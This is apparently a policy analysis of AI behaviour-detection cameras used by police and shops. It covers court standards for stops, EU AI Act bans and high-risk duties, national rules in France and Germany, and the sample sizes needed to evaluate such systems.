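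The city can reply that its software identifies nobody, and that linking police files, as in Hesse, reveals far more about a person than a few seconds of movement. That argument is serious when the software looks for punches, but weaker when there is no public list of the movements it looks for, because people crossing Kottbusser Tor can't know what might bring the police over. The French trial avoided that problem with its list of eight events. The court may never have to decide if Berlin's next government changes the law first.

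### Can an alert alone justify a stop?

No court appears to have decided whether police may stop someone only because behaviour software flagged them. The closest American case is probably United States v. Rickmon (2020), about ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire with microphones. An officer in Peoria, Illinois, stopped a car leaving the street where the system had just reported shots. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit compared the alert to an anonymous tip. It allowed the stop because the officer also had reports from emergency callers and had seen no other cars on the street. It did not decide whether the alert alone would have been enough. An alert that forecasts violence should count for less than one that reports shots already fired.

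The French trial law said that an alert alone could not be the basis for a decision about an individual. It did not say how much an officer had to add, so glancing at the screen and agreeing with the software might have been enough.

In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, summarised by the CNIL, the EU Court of Justice considered a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. It held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank's choice depends decisively on it. By analogy, a shop whose guards threw out everyone the software flagged could not defend itself by saying that a guard made the final decision. Police use of data falls under a separate EU directive, so the judgment would not directly bind a police control room.

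At Kottbusser Tor, a court may not have to decide whether an alert justifies a stop, because officers there can check people without individual suspicion. A man stopped after a false alert would find it hard to show that the software played a part unless the police recorded the alert and disclosed it to him. Where officers do need suspicion, a court would have to consider how often such alerts are right, which the police could not show without measuring their accuracy.

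## Which rules govern these systems, and which options fit the evidence?

No rule yet clearly requires the Berlin police to measure how often their alerts are right. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is the most likely source of such a requirement. It bans some uses, imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk, and leaves most software unregulated. Which category a behaviour camera falls into depends largely on what its maker claims the alerts mean.

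### Does the AI Act ban behaviour software?

The Act's original bans took effect on 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, regulators have been able to enforce them since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's turnover. The European Commission explained how it interprets the bans in its *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that these guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree with them.

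One ban covers software that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. The European Commission gives the example of police predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban doesn't cover crime maps, because they score places. Software that used a neighbourhood's risk score to score someone who lives there would count as assessing a person.

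This ban doesn't affect software that reports a punch, because that software doesn't forecast anything. Software that forecasts an attack is a harder case. EU law defines profiling to include the automated use of personal data to predict someone's behaviour or movements. The Commission says profiling also includes applying a profile built from past offenders to a new person. A system that learned how pickpockets move and then scored passengers on a platform would do roughly that.

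The Commission nevertheless places some forecasts outside the ban. Its example is software that flags "reasonably suspicious dangerous behaviour in a crowd" as a sign that someone is preparing a crime, as long as a person meaningfully assesses the result before anyone acts on it. The Commission treats what someone does on camera as an objective fact that others can verify.

This reading is generous, because the Act exempts software that supports a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". In the crowd example, the software picks someone out before any human assessment. Anyone can verify that a man is pacing, but not that his pacing is linked to a crime. A court might accept the Commission's view for a man drawing a knife and reject it for a man loitering.

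The Commission says the ban doesn't cover a business that profiles customers to protect its own interests, as long as any link to crime is accidental and secondary. That description fits a bank looking for irregular payments better than a shop using software designed solely to catch shoplifters. A seller of this software would do better to argue that it detects an act, such as hiding a bottle in a bag, rather than predicting one.

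### When a posture counts as an emotion

A second ban covers software that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes inferring intentions, provided the software uses biometric data. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than data protection law does, because the data doesn't have to be capable of identifying anyone. The European Commission counts body postures and movements as biometric data, so software that reduces people to stick figures can still fall under these rules.

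Software that only detects a visible gesture, such as a raised fist, is not emotion recognition, but the Commission says the definition covers software that infers from a student's gestures that he is furious and about to become violent. A European school that copied the system in Seoul could use it to report pushing, but would have to rely on a safety exception to predict a fight. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. It applies only when the use is strictly necessary to protect life or health, and preventing theft does not qualify.

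The ban doesn't apply on a public square. The Commission also says it doesn't stop a supermarket or bank from using cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, if there are safeguards and the cameras do not track employees. Stadiums and stations may use software to look for aggressive behaviour, even though it will sometimes analyse security staff. All these uses still count as high-risk emotion recognition if the software infers what people feel or intend.

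The Act also bans software that uses biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. A violence detector infers none of these, but a developer who added a filter for children or disabled people might create a high-risk system, because the Act's high-risk category for biometric categorisation covers a wider range of protected characteristics.

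The table applies these rules to three kinds of alert from the same pose-based software, used by police on a public square.

| Alert | Crime-prediction ban | Emotion recognition | Banned categorisation | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person is punching someone | No | No | No | Unclear |
| A person is about to attack | Probably not, if someone properly assesses the alert | Yes, but legal on a square | No | Yes |
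| A person is loitering and may be planning a burglary | Disputable | Yes, but legal on a square | No | Yes |

The last row shows a weakness in the scheme. If the seller renamed the alert "person stationary for ten minutes", the seller would no longer be claiming that the software infers an intention, and the case for calling it high-risk would be weaker. The operator would still see the same picture and might send the same patrol. The Commission warns companies not to avoid the emotion ban by relabelling emotions as "attitudes", and regulators could apply the same reasoning here. They would need to consider what officers do with the alerts as well as what the alerts are called.

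The Berlin tender that asks for "repeated appearances" could be legal or illegal under the Act, depending on how the software recognises people from earlier visits. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), following a person by a red scarf falls outside the rules on biometrics. However, matching a face or a way of walking against stored data can count as remote biometric identification. The Act bars police from using such identification live in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person.

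### Duties that start in 2027, or 2030

The duties attached to high-risk systems would address several of the failures in earlier trials. Developers must manage risks, check their training data and document how the system works. Operators must assign trained people who understand the system's limits and have the authority to stop it. Public authorities must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

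These duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system discussed here, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

For systems already in use before the start date, the European Union's duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If Berlin's software is high-risk, the police could run it at Kottbusser Tor for nearly four years before having to comply. A shop that installed high-risk software before December 2027 and never significantly changed it might never have to comply. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new footage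 counts as a significant change, so operators could have a reason to put off improvements.

Complying with the Act also doesn't give police permission to analyse people in public. That permission has to come from national law, as the Conseil d'État decided in the Nice case.

### National and city rules

France's permission for the Olympic trial expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The judges did not assess the software. Legislators then included an extension to 31 December 2027 in the legislation for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. Some members of parliament wanted the end of 2030 instead, partly because the 2027 date falls more than two years before the Games.

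In Germany, the states make most police law, so the rules vary. Baden-Württemberg, where Mannheim lies, allows software to analyse police video only for patterns of behaviour that point to a crime. Hesse changed its law in December 2024 to allow software that detects weapons and suspicious movements, and it also permits live facial recognition under certain conditions. Berlin's law allows behaviour analysis but excludes remote biometric identification.

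The British government opened a consultation in December 2025 on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. It asked whether the framework should cover "inferential" technologies, which try to work out people's emotions or actions. Including them would close a gap, because a law limited to identification would not apply to a camera that flags an unknown man for pacing. The consultation closed in February 2026, and no Act appears to have followed. British police still rely on general police powers, data protection law and the equality duty that the court applied in the Bridges case.

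Some American cities went further and banned predictive policing, including Santa Cruz, California, in June 2020 and Oakland in January 2021. The Santa Cruz ordinance covers software that predicts who is likely to commit a crime as well as where crime will happen, so it could plausibly cover a camera that forecasts an attack. The city council can allow an exception if it finds that the technology is supported by peer-reviewed research and will not perpetuate bias.

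State laws on biometrics mostly concern identity. The best-known one, in Illinois, lists fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eyes, hands or face. A shop that analysed only stick figures of people would probably fall outside it. Idaho took a more useful approach to risk scores. In 2019 it opened the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and barred developers from withholding them as trade secrets. Eric Loomis, who could not see the COMPAS formula in Wisconsin, would have had a stronger claim to see it in Idaho.

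### Should cities ban it or try it?

The case for banning forecasts of intent is that nobody can reliably tell when they are wrong, so a system can repeat the same mistake for years. A ban also doesn't require skilled auditors, who are scarce. But it depends on how the law defines these forecasts. A broad definition could outlaw software that detects people on railway tracks, which worked fairly well in France, while sellers could avoid a narrow one by relabelling their alerts.

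The American bans provide little evidence of what a city loses by giving up these tools. The police chief in Santa Cruz had already suspended the use of PredPol in 2017, so the city's 2020 ban changed almost nothing. New Orleans banned several surveillance tools in December 2020 but allowed police to use facial recognition again in 2022, after crime had risen. A city can therefore find it easy to ban technology that nobody is using, but have trouble keeping the ban if the police want the technology.

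A time-limited trial is attractive because it produces evidence and ends automatically if legislators do nothing. Without such a trial, Europe would have almost no public figures on false alerts. Critics reply that trials tend to become permanent because the city has bought the equipment, staff are used to it, and weak results become a reason to keep testing. The record supports the critics. French legislators sought an extension even though the Sénat had found the results inconclusive, and Mannheim's test has lasted eight years without published error rates.

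### Permission in advance and limits on use

Under prior authorisation, someone outside the police would have to agree that the software is needed in a particular place for a particular time. The AI Act's rules on searching recorded footage for a suspect's face offer a model. The European Commission explains that police need permission from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They must ask for it within 48 hours of starting the search. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. They must also record each use in the case file and send annual reports to regulators.

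This model is hard to apply to behaviour software. A judge who authorises a face search can ask what evidence links the suspect to the crime. When a behaviour camera scans everyone in a square, there is no suspect, so the judge could ask only about the place. The face-search rules prohibit untargeted searches, and the same standard would rule out most behaviour cameras.

Authorising the software's use in a particular place can still be worthwhile if the authority is independent and demands evidence. Under France's scheme, the authority in Paris was not independent, because the police prefect authorised the Paris police to use the software. The AI Act's procedure has no record yet, because it starts in December 2027 with the other duties for high-risk systems.

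A rule that police may not stop anyone solely because of an alert directly addresses the most serious harm. It costs little and protects people even if nobody knows how accurate the software is. The French law contained such a rule, and the AI Act has a similar one for face searches. But an officer may be able to comply just by glancing at the screen. The rule has barely been tested in France, because so few alerts there led to an intervention.

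The rule would be stronger if operators had to record, before sending a patrol, what they saw that justified sending it. "He is kicking a man on the ground" would be enough, but not "the system flagged him" or "he looked nervous", since nervousness predicted crime poorly at American airports. At Kottbusser Tor, where police have a general power to check people without suspicion, the rule would have no effect unless the city also barred them from using that power for stops that follow an alert.

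### Registers and audits

A public register lists where the software runs, what it looks for and who supplies it. It costs little, and people need to know about a system before they can challenge it. The resident of Moirans had to request documents to discover that the town was using Briefcam. A list of behaviours such as hitting and kicking reveals very little, though police sometimes object that such details help offenders. A stronger objection is that a register can list systems without showing whether they work.

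Existing registers have mostly left out the police or let them be vague. The AI Act requires developers and public authorities to register many high-risk systems in an EU database, but it puts law enforcement systems in a section the public cannot see. The British government requires its departments to publish records of their algorithms, but this is optional for police forces. New York City has required its police to publish policies on their surveillance tools since 2020, and the city's inspector general for the police found many of them too general to be useful. A register of behaviour cameras should therefore have required fields, including the number of alerts, how many were correct and how officers responded.

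Independent audits have the best record of finding problems that operators missed. In Los Angeles, the police ended the LASER programme a month after an inspector general criticised it. But audits often come late. In Chicago, the inspector general's report came out more than two months after the police had ended their own programme. Auditors also can't count alerts that nobody logged. Audits are therefore a poor substitute for a good trial, but they work well for checking afterwards whether a system still works.

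The evidence supports different combinations of these options for different tasks. For punches, kicks and people on railway tracks, a time-limited trial with a limit on stops and an independent audit is reasonable, because an operator can check the alert and there is a real possible benefit. For loitering and inferred intent, the Santa Cruz approach fits better, which is to ban the use and allow an exception only after research shows that the alerts predict something. A developer could do that research on recorded footage or in a silent trial, without sending police to anyone.

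### How large a trial has to be

An adequate trial starts with a silent phase, in which the software analyses live video and stores its alerts for later review without showing them to anyone in the control room. Before launch, hiding alerts about violence doesn't deprive anyone of help they would otherwise have had, though it would be wrong once staff rely on the system.

The number of harmless cases needed follows from a short calculation. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5 percent:

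n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that gives about 30,000 cases without a single false alarm. Software with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would pass this test only about 22 percent of the time, so a sensible tester would plan for a larger sample and allow a few errors.

For sensitivity, the tester needs real incidents. If the software catches a share s of them and the tester wants to estimate that share to within a margin d, the usual approximation is:

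n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

With s at 80 percent and d at 10 points, the answer is about 62 incidents. The table gives some other sizes.

| Aim | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Show a false positive rate below 1 in 10,000, with no false alarms | 30,000 harmless cases |
| The same, with one false alarm | 47,000 harmless cases |
| The same, with two false alarms | 63,000 harmless cases |
| Estimate a sensitivity of 80 percent to within 10 points | 62 real incidents |
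| Estimate it to within 5 points | 246 real incidents |
| Detect a gap between 80 and 60 percent sensitivity in two groups | about 80 real incidents per group |

A supplier could collect the 30,000 cases in about 17 minutes if each second of video from each of 30 cameras counted as one case. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would then mean about 260 false alerts a day. Neighbouring seconds of video are also nearly identical, so they are not independent cases. A contract should instead limit false alerts per day, because those are what the control room has to handle. If a silent month produced 300 false alerts, the daily average would be 10, with a margin of about one either way if the alerts were independent.

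Real incidents take longer to collect. If police learn, independently of the software, of ten assaults a month in view of a square's cameras, collecting 62 would take about six months.

Reviewers should also sample video that produced no alert, to find incidents that nobody reported, though this gives only a rough figure. Suppose they watch a random tenth of a month's footage and find two missed fights. The best estimate for the whole month is 20, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 72. They can get a better estimate by watching more of the hours when fights are common. If half the missed fights happen in a tenth of the hours, such as weekend nights, reviewers will find missed fights about five times as fast in those hours as in a random sample. To estimate the month's total, they then have to divide the number of fights found in each period by the share of that period's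 footage they watched, and add the results.

### Comparisons and a reason to stop

Measuring errors by group requires a separate sample for each group, since a system that detects 80 percent of assaults overall may detect far fewer when the victim uses a wheelchair. European operators used to have a legal reason to hesitate to run such tests, because recording someone's disability or ethnicity means processing sensitive data. A European Union regulation now allows operators to process this data to detect and correct bias, but doesn't require them to run the tests. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, won't suffice, and they must protect it and delete it afterwards.

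Once the alerts go live, the control room has to log each one and the action taken so that the system can be tested. Plainfield's patrol records made it possible to test PredPol there. The city also needs comparison sites, because crime on one square may fall for many reasons. If it is equipping several squares, it could choose the order at random and compare the equipped squares with those still waiting.

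Finally, the city should decide before the trial what result would end it. With 62 incidents, for example, the city could end the trial if the software detected fewer than 44. Software that catches 80 percent of incidents on average would detect so few only about 3 percent of the time. The rule could also set a maximum number of false alerts a day and a maximum gap between groups.

Evaluators should also fix the dates for checking the results in advance. If they test a useless system once at the usual 5 percent significance level, they have a 5 percent chance of finding a benefit by luck. If they check five times as the data accumulate and announce success at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 14 percent. They can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for the early checks.

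### How France and Berlin measure up

France's evaluation committee was independent of the police and transport operators, visited sites and published unflattering results. On these points it is the best example in Europe. But its mandate gave it no control over the data, so it relied on the users' own indicators and could only ask them to sample footage for missed events. It had no error rates by group and no comparison sites. A national laboratory tested the products before deployment, but that was no substitute for running them silently on the actual cameras.

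The French trial had an end date but no definition of failure. Supporters could therefore point to the intrusion alerts, critics could point to the fire and fall alerts, and parliament could extend the trial without breaking any earlier promise. A better mandate would let the committee choose the footage for review and set the thresholds before the first camera was switched on.

Berlin's planned evaluation looks weaker. The police are due to take part in it, the interior department has rejected an independent study of the software, and the law requires only a review of crime trends. There appears to be no public plan for silent running, error rates by group or a stopping rule. At the rate assumed above, the four-week trial phase at Kottbusser Tor would include only about ten independently reported assaults. If the software caught eight of them, its true sensitivity could be between about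 44 and 97 percent.

The city can still do better at its next sites. Alexanderplatz and Görlitzer Park are due to get the software in 2027, so the police could run it silently there for six months and draw lots to decide which site goes live first. The police should supply the data for someone else to evaluate. At Kottbusser Tor, the police would have to start saving random samples of unflagged video now, with strict limits on access, because an evaluator in 2028 can't check deleted footage for missed fights.
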